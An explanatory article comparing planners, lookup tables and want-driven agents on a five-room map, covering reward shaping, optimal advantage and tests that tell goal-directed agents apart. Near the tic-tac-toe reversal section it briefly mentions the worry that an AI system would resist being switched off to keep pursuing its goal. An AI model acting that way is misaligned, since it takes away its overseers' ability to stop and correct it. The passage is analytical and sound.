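# Goal-directed and non-goal-directed agents that behave the same

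## What does it mean for two agents to behave the same?

In decision theory, psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation, such as a rat in a maze, a person crossing a city or a program that plays chess. A goal-directed agent chooses its actions to bring about an outcome. Other agents act out of habit or reaction, or on wants that concern only their next step. An agent without any distant goal can take exactly the steps that a planner would take towards one, so an observer may see no difference between them. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they act the same over some stated range, which may be as narrow as a single run.

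Two agents that act alike in familiar surroundings can act very differently in new ones, so the question matters to people who predict animals, humans or machines. Sourbut (2022) points out in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* that an actor can look deliberate in its usual setting without deliberating, because the slow process that produced it has already found the useful behaviour and built it in as a reflex.

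### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, separates the agent from its environment and describes how they interact in time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, which includes everything about the situation so far that affects what can happen next. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it can be in. An action sequence contains much less than a policy, because it lists only the actions an agent takes in one run, in order.

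The agent's score for a run is the sum of its rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score from any state. The value function gives the total reward an agent can still expect from each state if it acts optimally from there on. Many tasks also involve discounting, which makes a later reward count for less than the same reward now, but the example below has none.

In Sutton and Barto's framework, the reward defines the agent's goal. This definition is too loose here, because an agent can collect the highest possible reward without internally representing the reward or the outcome that brings it. In the narrower sense, a final goal is an outcome that the agent pursues for its own sake and chooses its earlier steps to reach.

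### A map of five rooms

An agent is in a building whose five rooms form a ring. Doors connect them in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and back to 1. Dish F, a dish of food worth 10 points, can be reached directly from room 3. Dish W, worth 6 points, can be reached directly from room 4. The agent loses 1 point at every time step, even when it waits, and the run ends when it reaches a dish.

The penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to reach F quickly, as in the maze tasks that *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes, where a robot receives −1 for every step before it escapes. Without the penalty or discounting, the agent would receive the same total reward for reaching F after three hundred steps as after three.

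We can calculate the values by working backwards from the dishes. From room 3, the step to F subtracts 1 and the dish adds 10, so room 3 has a value of 9. Rooms 2 and 5 are each one step further away and have a value of 8. From room 4, dish W is one step away and would bring 6 − 1 = 5, but taking three steps through rooms 5 and 3 to F brings 10 − 3 = 7. Room 4 therefore has a value of 7, and an optimal agent there walks away from the nearer dish. From room 1, the door to room 2 gives a total of 8 − 1 = 7 and the door to room 4 gives 7 − 1 = 6.

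| Room | Exits | Best next step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rooms 2 and 4 | room 2 | 7 |
| 2 | rooms 1 and 3 | room 3 | 8 |
| 3 | rooms 2 and 5, dish F | dish F | 9 |
| 4 | rooms 1 and 5, dish W | room 5 | 7 |
| 5 | rooms 3 and 4 | room 3 | 8 |

The best route from room 1 is therefore 2, 3, F. No room has a tie for the best step, so any two optimal agents must do the same thing everywhere on this map. This depends on the numbers. If W were worth 8, an agent in room 4 would get 7 either by stopping at W or by walking on to F, so two optimal agents could behave differently there.

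### Four agents on one route

Four agents start in room 1, and all of them walk through rooms 2 and 3 to dish F.

The first agent is a recording. It stores three movements and replays them in a fixed order, keeping track only of its place in the list. The second, the table agent, looks up a stored action for each room. Its entry for room 1 is to move through a particular door, and nothing in the agent represents what is on the other side. The table agent serves here as the model of habit and reaction.

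The want-driven agent takes whichever next step it wants most in its present state. In room 1 it wants to be in room 2 more than it wants to be in room 4 or to stay put. In room 2 it wants room 3, and in room 3 it wants the dish. If it were in room 4 it would want room 5, and in room 5 it would want room 3. Each of these is a state-dependent want, meaning a preference about the next step that depends only on the agent's present state and refers to no later outcome. Somebody may have calculated the strengths of these wants from the whole map, but the agent itself makes no such calculation.

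The planner works out which actions lead to its final goal, dish F, and takes them. LessWrong's reference entry *Goal-Directedness* describes this kind of agent, defining a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. Such an agent may represent the state it desires, compare it with its picture of the current state, and plan how to get from one to the other.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a tic-tac-toe version of the planner and the table agent in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One player finds its best move by minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the strongest reply, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. The two play every game identically, but only the first seems driven by a goal. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post written in response, relates this pair to psychology's distinction between goal-directed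 behaviour, which is controlled by knowledge of consequences, and habits, which run more or less automatically once a stimulus triggers them.

The want-driven agent falls between the two. Unlike a pure habit, it has some knowledge of consequences, because it represents the next room and chooses its door based on where the door leads. But its knowledge and preferences both stop at the next room. In room 1 it wants only room 2, and not as a means to the food. So it does not pursue the final goal either.

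The want-driven agent is also not "myopic". *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses that term for an agent that cares only about its immediate reward. In room 4, a myopic agent would take dish W, because that step gives an immediate reward of 5 and any other step gives −1. The want-driven agent doesn't take W, because in room 4 it wants room 5 more.

Real agents may not fit such neat categories. In the comments on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Shah describes a program that solves simple mazes by following the right-hand wall. The program has no obvious model of the maze, but it still seems somewhat goal-directed to him, and he thinks goal-directedness is a continuous spectrum. The four agents on the map are best read as clear cases along that spectrum.

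### Wants that depend on place and wants that depend on the body

The wants described so far depend on where the agent is. In everyday talk, wants more often depend on the state of the body, such as hunger or tiredness. Hunger can vary independently of location. An agent that is equally hungry in rooms 1 and 4 needs to take a different door in each, so hunger alone cannot guide it along the route.

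The textbook's recycling robot shows the same gap. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its high-level decisions depend only on whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat. "Recharge when low" is a sensible rule, but the battery level doesn't indicate which corridor leads home, and a separate component handles navigation.

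A state can include both kinds of fact. Sutton and Barto count an animal's muscles and sense organs as part of its environment, so hunger can be part of the state too. With two levels of hunger, the map would have ten states instead of five. In room 1, a want-driven agent could then prefer to go to room 2 when hungry and to wait when full. On the current map, the agent's hunger does not vary, and its wants depend only on the room. It also matters what the agent wants. If hunger in room 1 makes it want dish F, three steps away, and it picks its door for that reason, then it has a final goal, even though that goal comes from hunger.

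### Three strengths of equivalence

In the weakest form of behavioural equivalence, two agents start in the same place and produce the same action sequence on one run, as all four agents do from room 1. They may still behave differently off that route. A table agent with a bad entry for room 4, one that sends it to dish W, would still walk 2, 3, F from room 1, and no one watching that run could detect the fault. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, may have had the same kind of fault on a far larger scale. It played with exceptional skill, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* raises the possibility that it would choose very badly in positions that never occur against expert players.

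A stronger form requires the agents to behave the same in every state of one environment, which is equivalent to having the same policy. The recording does not match the other agents in this sense. Suppose each agent slips on its first step and lands in room 4. The recording's second movement, which would have taken it from room 2 to room 3, runs it into a wall because room 4 has no door to room 3. Its third movement, into dish F, fails in the same way. It ends in room 4 with no movements left and a total of −3. The table agent, the want-driven agent and the planner all go from room 4 through rooms 5 and 3 to the dish, for a total of 10 − 4 = 6.

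The recording can be described as having a policy if the state includes the number of steps taken so far, but that policy still differs from the other three agents' policy. In the state "room 4, one step taken", the other three agents head for room 5 and the recording heads for the wall.

Researchers have seen this failure in practice. A standard collection of Atari video games that many of them used to test learning programs originally ran exactly the same way every time. A program could therefore reach high scores by memorising a fixed sequence of actions, as *First return, then explore* (2020) notes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested a crude program called the Brute, whose performance depends on this determinism. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a learning method that uses a neural network. In Beam Rider, the Brute averaged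 1,132 points, against 4,687 for DQN. The Brute failed when the experimenters introduced small random disturbances known as sticky actions.

In the version that *First return, then explore* describes, each step after the first has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. On the map, the recording would reach F only if its second and third movements both ran as recorded, which would happen in about 56% of runs (0.75 × 0.75). The table agent would sometimes lose a step but still arrive. A recording of a hundred movements, with no two neighbouring movements alike, would have practically no chance of finishing.

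In the strongest form of equivalence, the agents still act alike after their environment changes. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players have the same policy for the ordinary game. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player is still optimal, but the table player loses to almost anyone. In Shah's view, we describe an agent as pursuing a goal in order to predict what it will do in circumstances that are new to it. Comparable changes on the map would be a blocked door or worthless food in dish F. Even a claim of equivalence this strong needs a stated range of changes, since an environment can change in countless ways and two agents may act alike after one change but differently after another.

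### Same result, same behaviour, same mechanism

Behaving the same is also easy to confuse with getting the same result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality when different paths lead to the same endpoint. On the map, an agent that took the long way from room 1, through rooms 4, 5 and 3, would end at dish F like the others, but its behaviour would differ at the first door. Whether its result also differed would depend on what counts as the result, since it would reach the same dish but score 6 instead of 7.

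Two agents can behave differently and still earn the same total reward. Cherep and colleagues cite work by Seyde and colleagues (2021) on simulated machines whose controllers could only push at full strength or not at all. These controllers matched ordinary ones on the standard measure of reward, although their abrupt commands could damage a physical machine.

A mechanism is the process inside an agent that produces its actions. Agents can have different mechanisms but the same behaviour and result. The four agents in room 1 are one example. Another is a pair of planners, one that searches forward from its current room and one that searches backward from the dish.

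The simpler mechanism can also be the more robust one. Cherep and colleagues also discuss a comparison by Raffin and colleagues (2023) between learned walking controllers and a minimal oscillator, which repeats a rhythmic movement and takes no input from sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got sharply worse and the oscillator kept working. Similarly, if thick smoke kept the agents on the map from telling one room from another, the table agent could no longer find the right entry, but the agent following the recording would still walk 2, 3, F.

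## Can local wants produce the same optimal behaviour as a final goal?

Local wants can produce the same optimal behaviour as a final goal if the agent can always tell which state it is in and a few other conditions hold. A designer can build an optimal agent without a final goal by copying a planner's choices into a table, or by converting the value function into wants about the next step.

### Copying a planner into a table

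In a problem with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always knows its state, a table agent that uses only its present state can do as well as a planner that takes its whole history into account. This result goes back to Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, the method of working backwards that gave the room values above. The textbook chapter *Markov decision problems* refers readers to Martin Puterman's 1994 book for a full treatment.

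*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, proves that memory does not raise the best achievable score in problems with discounting. An agent's expected total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. For any agent with memory, there is a memoryless agent that chooses among the actions in each state in the same proportions, using these weighted counts. From the same starting state it has the same counts, so it earns the same expected total. The notes then show that an agent acts optimally from every state if it always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. One fixed action per state is enough, so the agent never needs to randomise.

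The map has no discounting, but the result is easy to check there. The agent loses a point for every step, so a route that returns to a room is worse than the same route with the loop cut out. Including waiting, the agent has three options in rooms 1, 2 and 5 and four in rooms 3 and 4, which makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 432 possible tables. Only one is optimal, and we can find it by putting the planner in each room and writing down what it does.

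There is always a table that does as well as an optimal planner, but it matches the planner step for step only if the planner's choice depends on nothing beyond the state. Suppose two equally good doors connected rooms 1 and 2, and a planner in room 1 alternated between them on successive runs. A table with one entry for room 1 would earn the same total but could not reproduce the alternation. To do that, its state would have to include the door used last time.

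A deadline also makes the time left part of the state. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* gives the optimal policy for a fixed number of steps as a separate rule for each time step, and Mansour (1999) likewise concludes that neither memory of earlier states nor randomising can improve on such rules. In room 4 with three steps left, the agent should head for dish F and earn 7. With two steps left, it can no longer reach F, so it should take W for 5. A table agent can do this too if it has a clock and an entry for each combination of room and time left.

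Rohin Shah's tic-tac-toe players, from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, are an example of the same construction. The minimax player counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and works back from finished boards. Every opening move leads to a draw against perfect play, so the player also needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally good moves. Someone can run this search once for every board and store the chosen moves, which the table player then uses without searching. Nine squares with three possible contents each give at most 19,683 boards, many of which can never occur in a game, so the "giant" lookup table is not that large, as a commenter on Shah's post points out.

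### Turning the value function into wants

The table agent does not want anything. To build a want-driven agent, we need scores for the next step that already account for everything further away. A technique called reward shaping provides them.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a task. *Reward Shaping* (2023), another set of lecture notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals through simpler actions. The extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

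Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this, although Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out their theorem. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the ordinary reward r, replace that reward with

new reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

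where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 on the map. Potential works like height on a hill. The agent earns a bonus for climbing and pays it back when it comes down, so it cannot profit by going round in a circle.

The proof is a matter of cancellation. Consider a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, without discounting. The bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

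because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the new total is the old total minus Φ(s₀). Every run from the same start loses this same amount, so the best run is still the best and the second best is still second. If chance affects the moves, the cancellation happens in each possible run and therefore in the average as well. With discounting, the factor γ makes neighbouring terms cancel in the same way and leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first of these terms shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, as long as the potentials have a limit.

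For problems without discounting, Klassen lists the further condition that every policy must eventually end the run. The map breaks this condition because an agent can wait in a room for ever. This does no harm here, because an endless run loses a point at every step, and potentials between 0 and 9 cannot make up for an unlimited loss. Endless runs therefore remain the worst choice after the change.

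The potential can be any set of numbers, but Ng, Harada and Russell singled out the value function as an especially useful choice. With that choice, the score for a step on the map is its immediate reward, plus the value of the next room, minus the value of the present room. Going from room 4 to dish W scores 5 + 0 − 7 = −2, and going from room 4 to room 5 scores −1 + 8 − 7 = 0.

| Room | Best step | Other steps | Waiting |
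|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | room 2: 0 | room 4: −1 | −1 |
| 2 | room 3: 0 | room 1: −2 | −1 |
| 3 | dish F: 0 | room 2: −2; room 5: −2 | −1 |
| 4 | room 5: 0 | room 1: −1; dish W: −2 | −1 |
| 5 | room 3: 0 | room 4: −2 | −1 |

These scores are the wants of the want-driven agent. Each score is the total number of points the agent would get by taking that step and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total it would get by acting optimally from the start. Researchers call this difference the optimal advantage. An agent that looks only at the scores for its current room and takes the highest-scoring step walks 2, 3, F from room 1 and 5, 3, F from room 4.

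A far-sighted agent that adds up these scores over the whole run behaves the same way. No score is above 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent can get it only by taking the best step in every room. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove this in general for rewards whose highest value in every state is 0. They also point out that the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to the future, then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is because the immediate reward contains all the information the agent needs.

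The same cancellation explains why the scores work for an agent that looks only one step ahead. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that if a run stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state stays in the total and can change which policy is best. In room 4, an agent with one step to go and the ordinary rewards should take dish W for 5 points, since moving to room 5 brings −1. With the new scores it should move to room 5, which scores 0, while dish W scores −2. The leftover potential is a defect for an engineer who wants shaping to leave short runs unchanged, but the want-driven agent depends on it, because it adds the value of being in room 5 to the score for moving there.

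### How accurate the wants need to be

For a one-step agent, only the ranking within each room matters. We could add 100 to every score in room 1 or double every score in room 2, and the agent would still take the same doors. The wants don't have to come from a potential. On a map that the designer knows, scoring the best step 0 and every other step −1 also works. Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that a bonus without the potential-based form will change the optimal policy in at least one environment. But that matters to a designer who needs a guarantee without knowing the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same.

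Rough estimates of value can be enough too. If a designer estimated room 5's value at 7.5 instead of 8, the agent in room 4 would still go there. Before subtracting the value of room 4, that step would score 6.5, compared with 6 for waiting or going to room 1 and 5 for dish W. If the estimate were 6.5, the step would score only 5.5, and the agent would rather wait or go to room 1. In one of the tests Klassen describes, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which a move succeeded 80% of the time, and estimated each square's value from its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A one-step agent with that estimate would head for the goal.

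How value estimates change from state to state can matter more than how well the agent they came from performs. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a short chain of states in which the optimal agent always moves right, despite a penalty on the way. The paper compares estimates from an agent that moves at random with estimates from a short-sighted agent. The random agent earns less from the starting state, but its estimates are a better guide because they follow the same trend as the optimal values. An agent that uses them can act optimally with a much shorter horizon.

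A one-step agent also has to avoid loops among its top-ranked moves. The map has no such loops, because each best step between rooms loses a point and scores 0, so it must lead to a room worth one point more. An agent that keeps moving to higher-valued rooms cannot return to one it has left. Without the step penalty, loops would be possible. All five rooms would be worth 10, since the agent could always collect F later, and waiting or moving between rooms would always score 0. The agent would have no reason to prefer the door that leads to the food, and it might circle the ring for ever. Discounting would restore the preference, because rooms further from F would again be worth less.

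### Far-sighted agents with badly made rewards

An agent that adds up its local rewards can go wrong where a one-step agent does not. Suppose we add 2 to every score in the table. The ranking in each room is unchanged, so the one-step agent still walks to F. But the agent that adds up its rewards now earns 1 point each time it waits, and the points stop when it reaches a dish. Its total can grow without limit if it stays away from the food.

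Randløv and Alstrøm met a similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation, as Randløv explains in a Danish article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight, and it fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. In the first steering experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, but heading the other way cost it nothing. According to the passage that Klassen quotes, it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It gained rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none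 on the rest.

We can reproduce the mistake on the map by adding a bonus of 3 points for going from room 1 to room 2 or from room 2 to room 3. The step from 1 to 2 now earns 2 points and the step back loses 1, so a far-sighted agent would go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. A one-step agent with the same rewards would reach F, because in room 2 it would compare 2 points for going forward with −1 for going back. If the bonus came from a potential, the agent would lose the 3 points again on the way back, and each round trip would lose 2 points, as it did originally.

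Knox and colleagues studied the difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 small grid worlds. They generated comparisons between short stretches of path and used them to train a program to estimate, with some error, the advantage of each action. One agent took the step with the highest estimated advantage, while another treated the estimates as rewards and maximised their total. The two performed equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by looking at the most rewarding loop in the environment. The reward-maximising agent never finishes if any loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total, even when finishing isn't best.

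Later attempts to make arbitrary guidance safe have also had problems. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward that depends on the current state into a potential-based one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) found that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

### When the agent cannot see its state

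Both the table and the wants depend on the agent knowing which room it is in. Rooms 2 and 5 each have two doors and no dish. Suppose they look identical, and the agent can tell only which door leads clockwise, in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The agent should go clockwise in room 2 and anticlockwise in room 5, but a table that lists rooms by their appearance has a single entry for both. If that entry is "clockwise", an agent in room 5 goes to room 4, whose entry sends it back, and it moves between the two rooms forever. If the entry is "anticlockwise", an agent in room 2 gets stuck in the same way between rooms 2 and 1.

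Randomising now helps, although it was useless when the agent could see its state. An agent that tosses a coin in the two identical rooms reaches F from room 2 in four steps on average and earns 6 points. An agent that remembers the room it has just left does better. It knows that it is in room 2 if it came from room 1, and in room 5 if it came from room 4, so it earns the full 8 points from room 2.

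If the agent wakes up in one of the two rooms and remembers nothing, it has to act on how probable it thinks each room is. Suppose it believes there is a 70% chance that it is in room 2. Going clockwise earns 8 points from room 2 and 6 from room 5, where it must turn round after reaching room 4, so the average is 7.4. Going anticlockwise earns an average of 6.6. We can treat the belief as the state and repeat the construction, which gives clockwise a score of 0 and anticlockwise a score of −0.8. If the chances were even, both directions would average 7. An agent that could read a sign with the room's number by giving up half a point would then do better to read it first, and would earn 7.5. A want-driven agent could do the same by wanting to read the sign.

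Such an agent needs memory or a belief, but it still doesn't need a final goal. Its belief is about where it is now, and its wants are still only about the next step. However, beliefs can take infinitely many values, so a complete table may no longer be finite.

### The objection that a goal made the table

Somebody had to calculate the table and the wants, and that calculation took dish F into account. If F had been worth 7 points then, the wants in room 4 would have favoured W by 5 points to 4. One might therefore say that the goal has only moved from the agent to the calculation. A commenter on Shah's post makes this objection to the tic-tac-toe example, adapting an earlier argument about consciousness and lookup tables. The commenter argues that creating the table, or even just specifying it, involves goal-directed behaviour.

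According to a reply in the same discussion, some goal, specification or desire does pick out the wanted behaviour from the many possible ones, but it need not be long-term or inside the system that acts. For example, someone may paint arrows through a hospital to lead visitors to the canteen. A visitor can follow the arrows there without knowing where they lead.

The objection is stronger as a claim about evidence. Someone who filled in the map's table at random, with an equal chance for every option in each room, would produce the optimal table once in 432 attempts on average. That table would work just as well as a calculated one, so the behaviour doesn't require a goal in the table's history. But a tic-tac-toe table is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation, so a perfect one is good evidence that some process selected the moves for their results, though not that the process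 is still going on inside the player.

Local wants can produce optimal behaviour without anyone working out the value function first. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two replies is better. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and several other systems of the time treated each reply as a one-step choice, even though conversations have many turns. They argue that this makes sense if people judge a reply by how far it falls short of the best possible choice. The learned score is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score serves the whole conversation because the people judging the replies already took later turns into account.

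Behaviour alone cannot show where such information is stored. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learning agents. One receives potential-based bonuses from outside as it learns. The other gets no bonuses, but its initial estimates of how good each action is include the potentials. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

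The reply to the objection is therefore right about an agent that only reads scores already calculated for it, but it depends on what we count as part of the agent. Suppose a robot on the map carries a floor plan, recalculates every room's value from dish F before each step, and then takes the step that scores 0. The component that chooses the step does the same job as the want-driven agent, but the robot as a whole is a planner if we count the component that calculates the values as part of it.

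## Which changes make the agents behave differently?

The planner and the want-driven agent behave differently when a change to the map alters the best next step in a room they visit. The planner works out its route from the current map, but the want-driven agent's scores and the table agent's entries still fit the old map until something updates them. In the examples below, every agent starts in room 1, the planner knows about the change, and no agent has had a chance to learn from the change's consequences.

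### A blocked door

Suppose someone locks the door between rooms 2 and 3. The planner can still reach dish F through rooms 4, 5 and 3, which takes four steps and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. Dish W would earn 6 − 2 = 4 points, so the planner immediately heads for room 4 on its way to F.

The want-driven agent still wants room 2 most, so it goes there. It can't enter room 3, so it can either wait, which scores −1, or return to room 1, which scores −2. It chooses to wait, and because its wants depend only on the room it is in, it makes the same choice at every later step. It stays in room 2 forever and loses a point each time. The table agent gets stuck in the same room, but it pushes at the locked door, because that is the only action its table lists for room 2.

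On the original map, the want-driven agent's second choices had no effect because it always got its first choice, but now they determine what it does. A want-driven agent with the simpler scores, 0 for the best step and −1 for every other, has no preference in room 2 between waiting and going back, so it might walk between rooms 1 and 2 forever.

### Worthless food

Now suppose that all the doors work but the food in dish F has become worthless. The planner makes dish W its goal instead of F and goes there through room 4, for a total of 6 − 2 = 4. The want-driven agent still goes through rooms 2 and 3 to F and ends with −3.

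A partial update doesn't help much. Suppose the agent can smell the spoilt food from room 3, and the smell only lowers its want for the dish. That want now scores −1 + 0 − 9 = −10. The agent still walks to room 3, because its wants in rooms 1 and 2 don't refer to the dish. It then stops, because waiting there scores −1 and each of the other rooms scores −2.

The table shows how many wants a designer would have to change to make the agent optimal again, with the value of each room in brackets.

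| Room | Original map | Door 2–3 locked | F worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | room 2 (7) | room 4 (6) | room 4 (4) |
| 2 | room 3 (8) | room 1 (5) | room 1 (3) |
| 3 | dish F (9) | dish F (9) | room 5 (3) |
| 4 | room 5 (7) | room 5 (7) | dish W (5) |
| 5 | room 3 (8) | room 3 (8) | room 4 (4) |

Locking one door changes the best step in two rooms. Spoiling one dish changes it in all five.

Many other changes would not make the agents behave differently. Locking the door between rooms 1 and 4 has no effect on either agent, because neither would use it from any room. Spoiling dish W also has no effect. A small drop in F's value may go unnoticed too. The planner switches to W from room 1 if F is worth less than 7 points, and from room 4 if F is worth less than 8. If F fell to 7.5, the two agents would still take the same route from room 1, so an observer would have to start them in room 4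 to see a difference.

Continuing towards a worthless dish doesn't prove that an agent has no goal. A planner whose goal was to reach dish F, whatever was in it, would also walk there. Anyone running this test has to assume that the agent's goal was the food.

### Tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed

In Rohin Shah's reversed version of tic-tac-toe, getting three in a row loses the game. As with the spoiled dish, the legal moves stay the same and only the value of the outcomes changes. The minimax player swaps its scores for winning and losing and searches again. If the table player has two crosses in the top row and the third square is free, its stored move still completes the row and loses.

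In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah connects this case to a common worry that an AI system would stop people from switching it off because it could not reach its goal once off. The system may never have faced an attempt to switch it off, so this prediction depends on it behaving like the minimax player and not like the table.

### A table large enough for every change

We can also give the table agent entries for the changed maps. The building has seven doors, counting the two that lead to the dishes, and each can be open or shut, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. If each dish can have any of ten values, there are 100 combinations of food. That makes 12,800 buildings with five rooms each, so the table needs 64,000 entries instead of five. With these entries, the table agent goes round through room 4 when door 2–3 is locked and goes to W when F is worthless. It matches the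 planner in all 12,800 buildings, though it still doesn't represent any outcome.

Somebody has to solve all 12,800 buildings in advance to fill in the table. The table agent also needs more information about its surroundings. In room 1, it cannot find the right entry without information about whether door 2–3 is locked and what is in both dishes. Each further door doubles the size of the table, so twenty more would make it about a million times larger. A planner needs only the state of the seven doors, the values of the two dishes and a method of search, and each further door adds one fact to its map.

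Even the large table covers only the changes its designer thought of. If someone moves dish F to room 5, none of the 64,000 entries applies, whereas a planner that can represent the move plans again. Passing a test with one or two changes therefore rules out the five-entry table, but not a table built for those changes. Such a table becomes less plausible as the range of changes gets wider and less predictable.

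### Why the first response matters most

An agent that learns from reward will eventually adjust its wants. In room 2, the want-driven agent's score for waiting was based on the door to room 3 still being open one step later. With learning, each unsuccessful wait lowers that score, from −1 to −2 and then to −3. After two waits, going back to room 1 scores higher. With more experience, the agent's want for room 2 also weakens, and in the end it walks 4, 5, 3, F on every run. An observer who saw only these later runs would see no difference between this agent and the planner.

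The agent's first response after the change is therefore the informative one, because the agent has not yet experienced any consequences of the change. Psychologists design their tests around this point when they make a food worthless to a trained animal and check whether the animal still works for it.

The agent has to know about the change. If the planner doesn't know about the locked door, it also goes to room 2. It then sees the lock, turns round and reaches F after six steps, for a total of 4. If it doesn't know about the spoilt food, it walks 2, 3, F as the want-driven agent does. A wrong first response may show only that the agent lacked information.

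### What an agent must know to succeed at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a wide range of goals instead of a single change. It proves that if an agent succeeds at them, its policy contains a model of its environment, meaning an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is. The theorem is about changed goals in a fixed environment, so it is closer to the spoiled dish example than to the locked door example.

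The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time. It must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent always sees its state and does not randomise. The map meets these conditions if an agent that reaches a dish starts again in room 1.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, such as reaching room 5 eventually and room 4 at the step after that. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

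They don't require the agent to be perfect. For every goal up to some maximum depth, it must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, an observer recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals and looking at its first action. The doors on the map always work, but suppose door 2–3 sticks and lets the agent through on 70% of its attempts. The observer, who doesn't know this figure, gives an agent in room 1 a goal it can meet in two ways. It can either start by waiting and then get through the door at most k times in ten attempts, or start by going to room 2 and then get through more than k times. The first action shows which alternative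 the agent is pursuing.

The observer repeats this with increasing values of k. When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so an optimal agent goes to room 2. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it waits. The observer can then estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds without ever watching the agent try the door. The estimate is the value of k at which the agent switches, minus a half, divided by the number of attempts. Here that is 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

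A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late. With δ at 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8 in the ten-attempt version. Richens and colleagues prove that the error can never exceed

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where p is the true probability and n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. A goal with a hundred attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt involves reaching the door and then getting a particular result, and the opening action adds one more. For the sticking door and a perfect agent, the limit is then about 0.046. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same limit if it keeps this up to a depth of 2,001. Long goals therefore demand an accurate model even from an agent that usually fails at them.

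For an outcome that is certain or impossible, p(1 − p) is 0 and so is the error, so the observer could recover the ordinary doors on the map exactly. Very rare outcomes are harder to recover, because the error can be large compared with the probability itself, and an imperfect agent may not need to learn about them.

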